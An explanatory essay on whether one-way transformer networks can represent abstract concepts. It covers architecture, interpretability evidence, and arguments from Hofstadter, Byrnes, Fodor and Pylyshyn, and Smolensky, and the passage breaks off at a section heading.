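# Can feed-forward networks represent abstract concepts? The arguments and the evidence from inside transformers

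## How a transformer processes text, and what counts as an abstract concept

A feed-forward network is a neural network in which signals move only from input towards output during a single run. Most large language models are feed-forward networks that use the transformer architecture. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed this architecture as a replacement for recurrent networks, in which later activity feeds back into earlier units. It is an open question whether one-way processing can represent abstract concepts. These are concepts whose instances share no surface form, such as "opposite", "same as", or "France" as it appears in an English sentence, a Japanese one and a photograph. A representation here is a pattern of internal activity that carries information about something and that later processing can use.

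Someone might doubt that a feed-forward network can represent abstract concepts for two reasons. First, people often reach an abstraction by revisiting what they have already taken in, as when a late idea about what a story means changes how they understand its opening line. Information in a feed-forward network moves only one way, so a late idea can't affect earlier processing. Second, the network has a fixed number of steps, because each layer acts once and then passes on its result. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter was surprised that such a network could do anything resembling deep thinking, as he said in a 2023 interview quoted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*. How much weight the doubt deserves depends on which routes information can take through a transformer and on what "abstract" means.

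### Layers and loops

The simplest feed-forward network is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of plain layers with no attention and no loops. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, h, and turns it into a new list:

h' = f(Wh + b)

W is a table of weights, and each of its rows gives one weighted sum of the incoming numbers. The list b contains a number to add to each sum. The function f is then applied to each result separately. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Without a nonlinear f, a stack of layers could compute only what a single layer can. With one, each layer can respond to combinations of what the previous layer picked out. Training determines the values of W and b for each layer.

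A recurrent network reads a text one item at a time and keeps a running state:

h(t) = f(W h(t−1) + U x(t) + b)

Here x(t) is the item at step t, U is a second table of weights, and h(t−1) is the state of the same units at the previous step. The state goes through the same weights once per word, so the number of processing steps grows with the length of the text. Whatever the network has computed by word five is available throughout its processing of word six. Training is slow because step t cannot begin until step t−1 has finished. Vaswani and colleagues wanted to remove this bottleneck.

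### From text to prediction

A transformer works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. A typical vocabulary has about 100,000 of them. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the input, and the original design adds a second vector that marks the token's place in the sequence.

From then on the model keeps one running vector at each position, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the starting vector and the results of all the layers so far. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. The vector has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Before the first layer, it holds little beyond the identity of the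 current token.

Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which copy information from other positions in the text to the current one. A head computes three vectors from the residual stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. To set how much position i takes from position j, the head multiplies the query at i by the key at j, number by number, adds up the products and divides by a constant. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that sum to one. The head then multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the results, multiplies the sum by a learned matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at i. In a language model, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Vaswani and colleagues enforce this by setting the scores for later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero.

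In an attention head, the strength of the link between two positions depends on what those positions currently contain, whereas the connections in a multilayer perceptron have the same strength for every input. The same head can therefore connect the second word to the ninth in one sentence and to the fourth in another.

The other part of the layer is the MLP block, which transforms each position separately. It is a two-layer perceptron that expands the vector (from 512 numbers to 2,048 in the original transformer), applies ReLU or a similar function, shrinks the result back to its previous size, and adds it to the stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how this can be viewed as a memory lookup. Each of the 2,048 intermediate units, or neurons, detects some pattern in the stream and has its own vector,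 which the block adds in proportion to how strongly the pattern is present. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) reports that the MLP blocks hold about two thirds of a model's parameters.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by one more table to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token, which completes one forward pass. To generate text, the software picks a token from these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the network again.

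### Two meanings of "feed-forward"

Vaswani and colleagues named the second part of each layer a "position-wise feed-forward network", which much of the technical literature shortens to FFN. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that it is "position-wise" because the same perceptron acts at every position, so identical vectors at two positions give identical results.

But researchers also call the transformer as a whole feed-forward. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, use the word to mean that nothing computed in a deep layer goes back to a shallower one. A network can be feed-forward in this sense without having MLP blocks, like the small transformers that Elhage and colleagues study, and a recurrent network can contain MLP blocks.

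Confusing the two meanings of "feed-forward" leads to mistakes. An MLP block processes one position at a time, so it can compare two words only after attention has brought information about them together. The transformer as a whole can compare them because it includes attention. The doubts about abstraction concern the one-way direction of the whole pass, so "MLP block" is a less ambiguous name for the component.

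### Which paths exist

Tang and Lu (2026), in *Turbo Connection*, give a compact rule for what each step of the computation can draw on. Write state(i, n) for the residual stream at token i after layer n. Then

state(i, n) = Layer n applied to state(i, n−1), together with state(1, n−1), …, state(i−1, n−1)

So layer n computes each token's vector using only the layer n−1 vectors of that token and every earlier token. The grid below shows this for a three-layer model and the text "The bank eroded". Each cell lists the vectors used at that step. "bank 1" means the vector at "bank" after layer 1, and layer 0 is the starting vector.

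| | The | bank | eroded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | The 2 | The 2, bank 2 | The 2, bank 2, eroded 2 |
| Layer 2 | The 1 | The 1, bank 1 | The 1, bank 1, eroded 1 |
| Layer 1 | The 0 | The 0, bank 0 | The 0, bank 0, eroded 0 |

The word "bank" is ambiguous until "eroded" indicates that it means a riverbank. The vectors at "bank" can't use information from "eroded", which comes later, so they stay ambiguous. The model can settle the meaning only at "eroded" or a later token, where attention can combine information from both words. If it does this at layer 2, layer 3 can use the result at that token and any later one, but layers 1 and 2 at later tokens cannot.

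No cell in the grid takes "bank 3" as input. Its only use is to predict the token after "bank", and when the model is processing text that somebody else wrote, that token is already given and the prediction is not used. When the model is generating text, the top layer's output can affect lower layers, but only by determining the next token, which enters at layer 0 of the next column. Tirosh and colleagues point out that this channel is narrow. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, whereas attention passes along whole vectors.

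The software that runs a language model stores the keys and values that each layer has computed for earlier tokens, and every later token can use them. Contrary to a common misunderstanding, the model therefore does not start afresh after every token. Adding a token to the text means computing one new column of the grid, and the old columns stay. Later tokens cannot use information that first appears at the top of a column unless it is reflected in the written token. Other positions also cannot read the activity inside an MLP block, only what the block added to the stream.

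The number of layers limits how many reasoning steps a transformer can chain together within a pass, however long the text, because a chain can go up through the layers only once. Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this limit in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*. They trained small networks to follow the values of variables through 100 simple statements such as "x = 5" or "if x = 4, add one to y". Each time a statement changes a variable, a transformer can find the new value only one layer further up, so after enough changes it runs out of layers. With three variables, a four-layer transformer reached 33.7% accuracy and an eight-layer one reached 47.4%. A version in which every layer could read the deepest results from earlier positions reached 99.1%. Recurrence alone was not enough, since an LSTM, a standard recurrent network, scored 82.8% with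 three variables but only 32.1% with five. Fan and colleagues attributed this to the LSTM having to fit all the values into a single vector.

These were tiny networks trained from scratch on one task, and a model can get around the limit by writing out intermediate values and reading them back. The experiment still gives a fair picture of what the missing path does in tasks where each step needs the result of the previous one, but many abstractions may not need long chains of such steps.

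The restriction is also a design choice. When a model generating text starts on a new token, every layer has finished with the previous one, so a shallow layer could in principle use the deeper layers' results for that previous token. Designers omit such links so that the model can process all the positions of a training text at once. But a link from a token's upper layers to its own lower layers would be circular within a single pass, as Tang and Lu note, and the model would have to run its layers again.

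Several recent designs add feedback. In *Attention Latent Feedback* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), each part of a layer can read the deeper results from the previous token. Average accuracy on seventeen benchmarks rose from 45.1% to 47.0% in a model with 4 billion parameters. Other models, called "looped", apply the same block of layers several times to each token. Xiong and colleagues mention Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Mini, which runs its middle layers three times. Findings about the ordinary one-way transformer may not apply to models with feedback or loops, and the successes of these models are little evidence of what a single one-way pass can do.

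### Five grades of abstraction

People who disagree about whether networks form abstractions often mean different things by "abstraction". At least five meanings are worth separating, ordered here roughly by how much each seems to require of a network.

The most modest grade of abstraction is a category that stays the same when appearances change. "France", "フランス" and a picture of the Eiffel Tower have nothing in common as strings or pixels, but a network with this grade of abstraction would respond to all three with some shared internal pattern. Critics tend not to be impressed by this because, in principle, a long list of surface patterns wired to one output could achieve it.

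The next kind of concept is a hidden property of the context, something true of the situation but not stated in the text, such as whether a conversation is a real request or a staged test. The clues may be far apart, and each may be inconclusive alone, so the network has to combine them.

To represent a relation, such as "same" or "different", a network has to respond to how two items relate to each other, including items it has never encountered. The pairs "7, 7" and "cat, cat" are both instances of "same" but have no content in common, so a detector tuned to particular contents is not enough.

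Another kind of abstract concept is a role that anything can fill, such as the first item in a list. In "pear, anvil, Tuesday" the first item is "pear", but in another list it may be a newly invented word. Variable binding means linking a role to whatever fills it. The link must be temporary and must not change either the role or the filler. Following "x" through the statements in Fan and colleagues' experiment also requires binding, and is harder because the filler keeps changing.

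The most demanding grade is a relation between relations, such as whether two pairs show the same relation. "A, A" matches "B, B" because the items in each pair are the same, and "A, B" matches "C, D" because the items in each pair are different. "A, A" and "C, D" don't match. To judge this, a system has to compare the items within each pair and then compare the results.

A very small feed-forward network can tell whether two pairs stand in the same relation, at least in a restricted setting. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) write out such a network in full in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. It takes four inputs, x1 to x4, each 0 or 1, and treats them as two pairs. The first layer has one unit for ReLU(x1 − x2) and another for ReLU(x2 − x1), and the same for x3 and x4. If the members of a pair are equal, both of its units are 0; if they differ, one unit is 1.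 Let d1 be the sum of the first pair's units and d2 the sum of the second pair's, so each sum is 0 for "same" and 1 for "different". The second layer then computes ReLU(d1 − d2) and ReLU(d2 − d1), which are both 0 exactly when the two pairs stand in the same relation. (The full network has two more units in this layer, but these two are enough for inputs of 0 and 1.) The whole calculation applies the formula h' = f(Wh + b) twice, with no loop.

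This example shows that one-way processing can represent a relation between relations. But the weights are given rather than learned, and the simplified calculation is less abstract than it looks. For example, the pairs 5, 2 and 7, 6 are both "different", so their relations match. Yet a is now 3 and b is 1, so the network classifies the relations as not matching. The two units compare the size of the difference, which coincides with the relation as long as every input is 0 or 1, so tests using only zeros and ones would not reveal the error.

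### Three strengths of evidence

Anyone who studies a trained model can make the same mistake, so it is worth asking how strong a piece of evidence is before asking what it is evidence for.

The weakest kind of evidence shows that a property can be read out of the network's activity, usually with a probe, a simple classifier trained on that activity. To look for sentiment, for instance, a researcher records the residual stream on many positive and negative sentences, trains the probe to separate the two sets, and tests it on sentences held back from training. Ferrando and colleagues give two reasons for caution. The probe may have learned the task by itself, with little help from the network, so some researchers run a control with scrambled labels. Even a highly accurate probe also shows only a correlation, because the model may carry the information without using it.

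When a simple probe succeeds, it has often found a feature, which is a direction in the network's activity that stands for one property of the input or context. In a classic example, subtracting the word vector for "Spain" from the one for "Madrid" and adding the difference to "France" gives a vector close to "Paris", so the difference behaves like a direction for "capital of". Researchers look for directions because single neurons are often hard to interpret. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, possibly because models store more features than they have dimensions.

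Evidence that a model represents a concept is stronger if the readout also works on new kinds of cases. Held-back sentences from the same collection are a weak test because they share its quirks. If a probe trained on English film reviews has found sentiment, and not just a list of English adjectives, it ought to work on hotel complaints written in Korean. Claims about abstraction are hard to support without this kind of test. The instances of an abstract concept by definition do not look alike, so a readout that works only on similar-looking cases is not enough evidence that the model represents one.

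Finally, a researcher can make a causal intervention, changing the activity to see whether behaviour changes as predicted. Patching involves running the model on two inputs and copying some internal activity from one run into the other. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate it with a patch that flips a model's answer from "Italy" to "France". Ablation removes a piece of activity. A researcher can also swap one feature for another. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 Anthropic paper, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, and it answered "Soccer". When they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby" partway through the pass and left the rest of the activity unchanged, the model answered "Rugby".

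Interventions have weaknesses too. Zeroing out activity or adding noise can push a model into states it would never otherwise reach, where its behaviour may mean little. Geiger and colleagues describe a safer method, called an interchange intervention, which uses only values that the network produces on another input. Null results are also hard to interpret, because other parts of a model sometimes make up for the disabled part.

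A causal effect also doesn't establish what the activity represents. The swap from "Soccer" to "Rugby" is good evidence that the direction helps to determine the answer, but on that evidence alone, the direction could stand for the word the model is about to output rather than the sport. To distinguish these possibilities, one could ask a different question, such as how many players are in a team, and see whether the same swap changes the answer from eleven to fifteen.

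## The argument that abstract thought needs feedback loops

The case against one-way networks has four premises:

1. One-way processing only filters its input. Each layer passes on some of what it receives and adds nothing new.
2. Forming a concept means revising an interpretation in the light of higher-level results.
3. Such revision needs loops, which carry those results back to earlier stages.
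4. A single transformer pass has no loops.

If these premises are all true, a transformer cannot form an abstract concept within one pass. The conclusion follows even without the claim about filtering, and none of the writers discussed below relies on that claim. It is also the easiest premise to reject, because the small network described earlier computes whether two pairs stand in the same relation, although none of its four inputs carries that information alone.

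"Forming" a concept can mean learning it or applying it. A child may take months to learn what a mammal is and then recognise a new animal as one in a moment. Learning and recognition are more separate in neural networks than in people. During training, errors in the output change the weights of every layer, including the earliest, so high-level results do reshape low-level processing over many examples. After training, the weights stay fixed and each pass runs only forwards. The argument could therefore mean that a pass cannot apply a concept the network has already learned, or that it cannot acquire a new one. A network might easily apply learned concepts in a single pass but fail to acquire new ones.

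### Hofstadter on thought and on the self

The best-known source for the premises about revision and loops is Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He described the mind as having levels, with neurons at the bottom and "symbols" (patterns of activity that stand for concepts) at the top. The top level influences the bottom level, which in turn determines the top. Hofstadter called this kind of circle a strange loop and expected it to explain ideas and analogies as well as consciousness.

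Copycat, a program he later developed with his student Melanie Mitchell, illustrates what he had in mind. It solves letter puzzles. For example, if "abc" changes to "abd", what should "mrrjjj" change to? One reasonable answer is "mrrkkk", which replaces the last group of letters with the next letter of the alphabet. But someone who has seen "abc" as a rising sequence may look at "mrrjjj" again and notice that its groups have one, two and three letters. The answer is then "mrrjjjj". The lengths seem irrelevant until a higher-level idea prompts a second look. In Copycat, small routines group the letters, the groups activate concepts, and the active concepts trigger a search for more instances of themselves, so a concept can change how the program reads the letters that suggested it.

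*I Am a Strange Loop* (2007) is mainly about the self. A person perceives the world through concepts, including a concept of themselves, which affects what they do and perceive next. Hofstadter described this loop as abstract and said he did not mean a physical circuit. In *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza* (2025), the science journalist John Horgan asked him whether the idea solves the mind–body problem. Hofstadter replied that it explains what "I" and consciousness are.

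These are separate claims. A network could represent "opposite" without having any concept of itself, so lacking an "I" would not show that it lacks abstractions. Readers often combine the two claims. In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) read the 1979 book as arguing that self-reference is central to intelligence, and replied that nobody had needed to build self-reference into language models. One of his readers objected that Hofstadter had used self-reference to explain consciousness, not intelligence. The objection fits the 2007 book better than the 1979 one.

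In the 2023 interview, Hofstadter said it still made no sense to him that deep thinking could come out of a network whose physical wiring runs only one way, but that this just showed he was naive. He also wondered whether the human mind was less complex than he had imagined when he wrote the two books. He admitted that an expectation had failed, but he did not say which premise he had given up. His change of mind is also weak evidence about what a network can do in a single pass, because he was reacting to what chatbots write. A chatbot makes one pass per token, and each pass takes the text written so far as input.

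Hofstadter went further in a 2026 paper, *Is there an "I" in AI?*. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache quote its central test in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). According to Hofstadter, words refer to things when they "act like" those things, and thinking is then taking place behind the words. Where there is thinking, he argues, there is also consciousness and a genuine "I". This test does not depend on how a system is wired. Hofstadter once explained the "I" by the loop, but he now treats thinking as sufficient for it. He also warns against treating life, thought and consciousness as properties that a thing either has or lacks.

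Dehaene and Naccache call this position behaviourist and worry that it reads too much into words. They would rather look inside the system to settle the question. That seems right for abstraction too, because a model could produce the right words in several ways, only some of which would involve a concept.

### Lunt's version: too wide and too linear

Lunt (2025), a programmer, makes a version of this argument in *My AI Predictions for 2027*. Lunt thinks language models are good at shallow thinking but terrible at deep thinking, and blames their architecture. Lunt uses "shallow thinking" to mean recall and the deliberate manipulation of information, including arithmetic of any length, and "deep thinking" to mean the unconscious mind making a new and useful connection, as in a clever joke. Lunt acknowledges that this view is based on intuition from using the models on real programming problems.

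One complaint is that the networks are too wide for their depth. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers, each up to 49,152 units wide. Lunt infers that, before writing the next token, the model cannot solve a problem that takes more than 96 steps. Lunt's example is the Collatz procedure, which halves a number if it is even and otherwise triples it and adds one. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps to reach 1. The number of steps is limited, but 96 is not the exact limit because a layer can do more than one elementary operation.

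Lunt also thinks width discourages abstraction. People cannot memorise everything they encounter, so they have to condense it, but a very wide network has room to store many patterns separately. It might have one version of "correlation is not causation" for psychology and another for software testing, with no general concept to connect them. Lunt grants that language models form abstractions, though less than humans do.

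This worry has little to do with loops, because a recurrent network with enough storage could also memorise instead of generalising. Researchers can check whether a model uses one internal pattern in both fields, and the answer need not depend on whether the network has feedback loops.

Lunt complains that networks without loops are "too linear". To solve a hard problem, a person tries several paths, notices when one is leading nowhere and goes back. A transformer cannot return to an earlier layer, so Lunt thinks it is stuck with whatever path it has taken. Lunt is defending the premises that revision needs loops and that a forward pass has none, but the revision described here is more a search for a solution than the forming of a concept.

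Lunt supported this by comparing a language model to a person who must write down one word after every ten seconds of thought and then loses all memory of the problem, with only the written words left to work from. Lunt wrote that the model's working memory is "completely wiped" after each token.

Several commenters pointed out that this is wrong, because the model keeps the keys and values for earlier tokens. Lunt replied that storing them only saves computation, and narrowed the claim to the activity inside each MLP block, which later tokens cannot access. One of the commenters, Radford Neal, answered that this activity is fully determined by the block's input, which later tokens can access. The blocks are also shallow, so the model can recompute the activity in a few steps.

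Lunt is partly right. Results from later layers cannot guide earlier layers, and this leads to some repeated work. If layer 7 detects that a passage is political, it has to detect this again at the next token, because only the layers above it can use the earlier result.

Lunt then concluded that a network needs more layers as the text gets longer, because each token's result comes one layer after the previous token's. That is true when each result depends on the one before, as in the variable-tracking task Fan and colleagues used, but a property like "political" doesn't require this, because one attention step can collect evidence from all the earlier tokens at once. Many abstract concepts seem closer to "political" than to variable tracking.

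A commenter argued that people can react consciously in about 200 milliseconds, and that a neuron takes about one millisecond to influence its neighbours, so the reaction can involve a chain of at most 200 neurons. The brain is also far wider than GPT-3, so it is odd to fault GPT-3 for being "too wide". Lunt replied that nobody does deep thinking in 200 milliseconds. That is fair, but it limits the argument to long deliberation. Seeing that "hot" and "cold" are opposites is already abstraction, and it doesn't take long.

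### Byrnes's version: understanding as a search

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, made the premise about revision more precise in *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* (2020). He starts from an approach called analysis by synthesis. For example, a program can identify a handwritten digit using ten generative models, each of which describes how one digit tends to look. The program calculates how well each model accounts for the image and picks the one that fits best.

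Byrnes suggests that the cortex contains many generative models, most of which predict the activity of other models. The models for "purple" and "jar" can be active together because their predictions are compatible, but those for "stationary" and "dancing" make conflicting predictions. When a person looks at something, a forward sweep activates the most promising models. Signals then pass back and forth between them, and incompatible models compete until a consistent set wins. This would explain why someone can stare at a photograph for a minute before seeing a camouflaged animal, since the search can take that long.

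Byrnes accepted that understanding involves revision but denied that revision needs a physical loop. He conjectured that one transformer layer can approximate one step of message-passing, and noted that GPT-3's 96 layers leave room for many steps. He strongly believed that GPT-3 had captured human-like concepts and could combine them in a human-like way.

In his view, a transformer cannot keep searching for longer within one pass, as a person can by continuing to think. If its layers reproduce roughly the first 100 milliseconds of the brain's search, one pass can never go beyond that. He also doubted that a transformer could properly learn an unfamiliar concept, such as quantum capacitance, from one good explanation in its training data. He had very low confidence in all this and nearly deleted the post. In 2023 he added a notice that readers should not assume he still agreed with most of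 it.

Byrnes's comments on his later post, *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), give a better idea of his current view. In his thought experiment, developers train a language model on text with everything about linear algebra removed, then put linear algebra textbooks in its context window, the text it can read while answering. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail to answer tricky questions that go beyond the books. Nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrices and matrix multiplication. Since later layers never feed earlier ones, the number of layers limits how many such steps fit in a pass.

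One commenter replied that the model could write down what it had understood, and a later pass would read this explanation in its early layers and start from there. Byrnes answered that the explanation is just more textbook, and each new pass has to make sense of the whole thing from scratch. The commenter thought training might teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers. Nobody had tested this, so both sides were guessing how far a good explanation can compress a subject.

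Another commenter asked what would happen if the first layer could read the final layer's result from the previous token. If that solved the problem, the missing feedback loop would be the cause. But Byrnes also says that real understanding has to be in the weights, and a recurrent network with fixed weights would have the same difficulty. His argument therefore combines two obstacles, one-way flow and the lack of learning after training, and only the first concerns feedback loops.

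Either way, the argument is now about acquiring new concepts. In the same comments, Byrnes says language models are generally great at using concepts already in their training data. Someone who agrees with him has no reason to doubt that a single pass can represent "opposite" or "France".

### What feedback does in the visual brain

The brain has many feedback connections, and neuroscientists have studied their role most closely in vision. In *The Distinct Modes of Vision Offered by Feedforward and Recurrent Processing* (2000), Victor Lamme and Pieter Roelfsema distinguish two phases of the response to an image. In the first, activity sweeps from the early visual areas to the higher ones within about a tenth of a second. Neurons are already selective at this stage, and some in the higher areas respond to complex shapes. In the second, feedback and sideways connections change these responses.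 For instance, a neuron in the primary visual cortex may come to respond more strongly if its small patch of the image belongs to a figure rather than the background. Lamme and Roelfsema link this second phase to attention and awareness.

A single feed-forward pass through the visual system seems to be enough to recognize some categories. Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996), in *Speed of Processing in the Human Visual System*, showed people unfamiliar photographs for 20 milliseconds each and asked whether they contained an animal. Electrical activity at the scalp differed between animal and non-animal pictures after about 150 milliseconds. That leaves little time for repeated feedback, because the signal has to pass through many stages. This is some evidence that one-way processing can pick out a category whose members look very different from one another. It isn't conclusive, because animal photographs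 may share simpler cues, such as a blurred background, and 150 milliseconds could be enough for brief local feedback.

The brain takes longer to identify the object in other images. *Evidence That Recurrent Circuits Are Critical to the Ventral Stream's Execution of Core Object Recognition Behavior* (Kar, Kubilius and colleagues, 2019) reports recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, a high-level visual area. The researchers found hundreds of images on which primates did better than feed-forward networks. For these images, the object could be identified from the neural activity about 30 milliseconds later than for images that were equally easy for primates and that the networks could also handle. The networks also predicted the late activity poorly. This is the best evidence here for the premise that revision needs loops, because the extra time appears on the images where feed-forward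 networks fail.

But the same study weakens that premise as a claim about all possible systems. Very deep feed-forward networks and fairly shallow recurrent networks both predicted the late activity better than shallower feed-forward networks did. Kar and colleagues took this to suggest that additional layers and recurrence can achieve equivalent results. The brain has few visual stages, so it may need to reuse them. An artificial network can have more layers instead, because a designer can unroll a fixed number of loops into layers.

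The experiments also concern the recognition of objects in pictures, so they don't test whether someone needs feedback to grasp a relation such as "opposite" or to learn a concept. Timing is indirect evidence. Feedback would produce a late response, but slower one-way routes could contribute to it.

Research on consciousness gives another reason to expect late feedback. Dehaene and Naccache argue that a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a global workspace, a network that shares it across the brain. About 250 milliseconds after a stimulus appears, activity suddenly amplifies itself and spreads, strengthening even the circuits that first extracted the information. A stimulus below the threshold of awareness produces only a limited wave of activity that soon dies away.

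Yet some processing of meaning happens without that later stage. In *Imaging Unconscious Semantic Priming* (1998), Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues asked people to judge whether a number was larger than five. Just before it, they showed another number that the participants did not consciously see. People answered faster when both numbers fell on the same side of five, even when one was a digit and the other a written word. This suggests that the brain can use a simple abstraction across different surface forms without the large, sustained loops of conscious thought, though the result doesn't rule out all feedback.

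### What Dehaene and Naccache say a transformer lacks

Dehaene and Naccache responded to Anthropic's discovery of the J-space, the small part of a language model's activity that holds concepts the model is ready to put into words. They find many similarities between the J-space and the brain's workspace, but say a key difference is that language models lack autonomous recurrent activity. Loops within the cortex, and between the cortex and the thalamus, sustain the brain's workspace. A transformer only reacts to input and has nothing like the spontaneous activity of a resting brain, which sleep and anaesthesia disrupt. At first sight, it also has no strange loop with which to develop a self.

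They then give two reasons why the difference may matter less than it seems. First, the J-space extends over successive layers, which carry out computations one after another, for example in mental arithmetic, so depth in the network could serve the role that time does in the brain. Second, the model reads back its own output as it writes, which links its present state to earlier and later ones.

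Only the point about depth supports the idea that a single pass can represent abstract concepts. The point about written tokens relies on a loop outside the pass. Dehaene and Naccache report a later analysis that gives the point about depth some support. In it, early layers represented both readings of an ambiguous input, and the J-space in later layers quickly settled on one. This resembles the competition between interpretations that Byrnes described, although all the signals move forwards.

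They endorse only the argument's premise about the transformer's wiring. They never say that concepts require recurrence, and they describe language models as containing "sophisticated and structured representations of concepts". Their reservations concern a continuing self, spontaneous activity and consciousness. Citing them against abstraction in transformers would repeat the mistake of treating Hofstadter's theory of the self as a theory of concepts.

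### What would refute the argument

A fluent conversation or a long written proof cannot refute the argument, because the model produces both by taking its earlier output as input, which is a feedback loop. The test has to use an ordinary feed-forward transformer that must answer with its next token.

To show that a network represents an abstract concept within a single forward pass, researchers would need both a readout that works on new kinds of cases and an intervention that changes the network's answers as predicted. Success with "France" in several languages would refute the claim that every abstract concept needs feedback loops. A defender could still argue that harder concepts need them, so success with a relation such as "same", or with variable binding, would be stronger evidence against the argument.

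Even that would not settle the narrower claims. To test Lunt's worry about duplicated concepts, researchers could alter one internal pattern for "correlation is not causation" and see whether the model's reasoning changes in both psychology and software testing. Byrnes's prediction would fail if a model whose training data contained no linear algebra learned it from textbooks in its context and used it to solve new problems.

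The argument would gain support if researchers found a task on which a network with feedback loops forms an abstraction and a one-way network fails however many layers it has. The vision experiments weigh against the argument, since adding layers brought the one-way networks closer to the brain's late responses.

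## The argument that abstract thought needs symbols and variables

Another objection to neural networks is that abstract thought needs reusable parts and variables, which ordinary networks don't have. A symbol system builds complex expressions from such parts, as algebra builds "x + y" from "x", "y" and "+", and its rules apply to whatever fills a variable. On this view, feedback loops would not help, because a loop carries activity back to earlier units without giving it any structure. In simulations by Phillips and Halford, both feed-forward and simple recurrent networks generalised less well than people did.

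The objection combines two claims, that abstract thought needs variables and that networks lack them. Finding variables inside a trained network would refute only the second claim.

### Thoughts that share their parts

Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) is the classic statement of the objection. They start by observing that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, a property they call systematicity. They contrast this with learning a language from a phrase book. A tourist could memorise "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers don't have gaps like that, although they do have gaps in vocabulary, and can know the word "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer".

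They say this is because the two thoughts contain the same parts in different arrangements. They apply the same reasoning to inference and argue that a mind that can conclude P from "P and Q and R" should also be able to conclude P from "P and Q". They also expect most animals to be systematic, and bet that an animal that can learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle can also learn to pick the one where the triangle is larger than the square.

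A network might represent the thought that John loves the girl with two features, "John-as-lover" and "the-girl-as-loved". But "John-as-lover" would then be no more connected to "John-as-loved" than to "has-a-handle", so the network could have one and lack the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that someone could build a network with both, but they object that nothing about networks explains why people who can think that John loves the girl can always also think that the girl loves John.

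They also accept that a network could implement a symbol system, much as transistors implement a computer, but say that the symbols would then explain the thinking and the network would be the hardware. *Systematicity redux* describes the resulting dilemma: a network theory of the mind either fails to explain systematicity or explains it by implementing a language of thought, and so offers no alternative to one. This is a problem for anyone who wants to do without symbols, but it doesn't rule out abstract concepts in a feed-forward network, because a network that implements symbols can represent them.

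### Roles and fillers as vectors

Smolensky, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* (1988), showed how vectors can carry this kind of structure, and he later used the idea to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn. Suppose the vector for John is (2, 1) and the vector for the girl is (1, 3). Adding them gives (3, 4) whoever loves whom, so the sum loses the structure. His solution is to give each role a vector too, such as (1, 1) for the lover and (1, −1) for the loved. To bind a filler to a role, multiply each number in the filler by each number in the role. Then add up the bindings. (The example leaves out "loves", which would have a role of its own.)

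| Thought | Lover binding | Loved binding | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| John loves the girl | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1, −1, 3, −3 | 3, 1, 4, −2 |
| The girl loves John | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 2, −2, 1, −1 | 3, −1, 4, 2 |

The sums now differ, and simple arithmetic recovers the fillers. We find the lover in the first row by splitting the sum into the pairs (3, 1) and (4, −2), multiplying each pair by the lover vector (1, 1), adding, and halving. This gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and (4 − 2)/2 = 1, which is John. The loved vector gives (3 − 1)/2 = 1 and (4 + 2)/2 = 3, which is the girl. Recovery is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. If a network uses too many roles, the fillers gradually become harder to tell apart.

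Any filler can go with any role, so a network that can represent one of the thoughts in this format has what it needs to represent the other. Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin later objected that the word "John" is physically present in the sentence "John loves the girl", but the list 3, 1, 4, −2 contains no separate part for John. They argued that a part that isn't there can't cause anything. It was also unclear why a network would use this format unless somebody designed it to.

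In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of small network to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. These included multilayer perceptrons, which have neither attention nor loops. Each perceptron compressed the list into one vector and produced its output from that vector. The researchers then fitted a formula of Smolensky's type to these vectors, with letters as fillers and places in the list as roles. When they replaced the real vectors with the formula's, the perceptrons still produced a completely correct output more than 99% of the time on average. A formula that recorded which letters were present but not their places did badly.

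The researchers also edited single bindings. For example, when they subtracted "C in third place" from a vector and added "D in third place", the network almost always responded as if the list had contained the D. A binding can therefore affect behaviour even though no unit is reserved for it, which is a good answer to Fodor and McLaughlin. Nobody had built roles and fillers into these networks, so training alone can produce them. Fodor and Pylyshyn could still reply that training does not guarantee this result.

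### A network that cannot copy odd numbers

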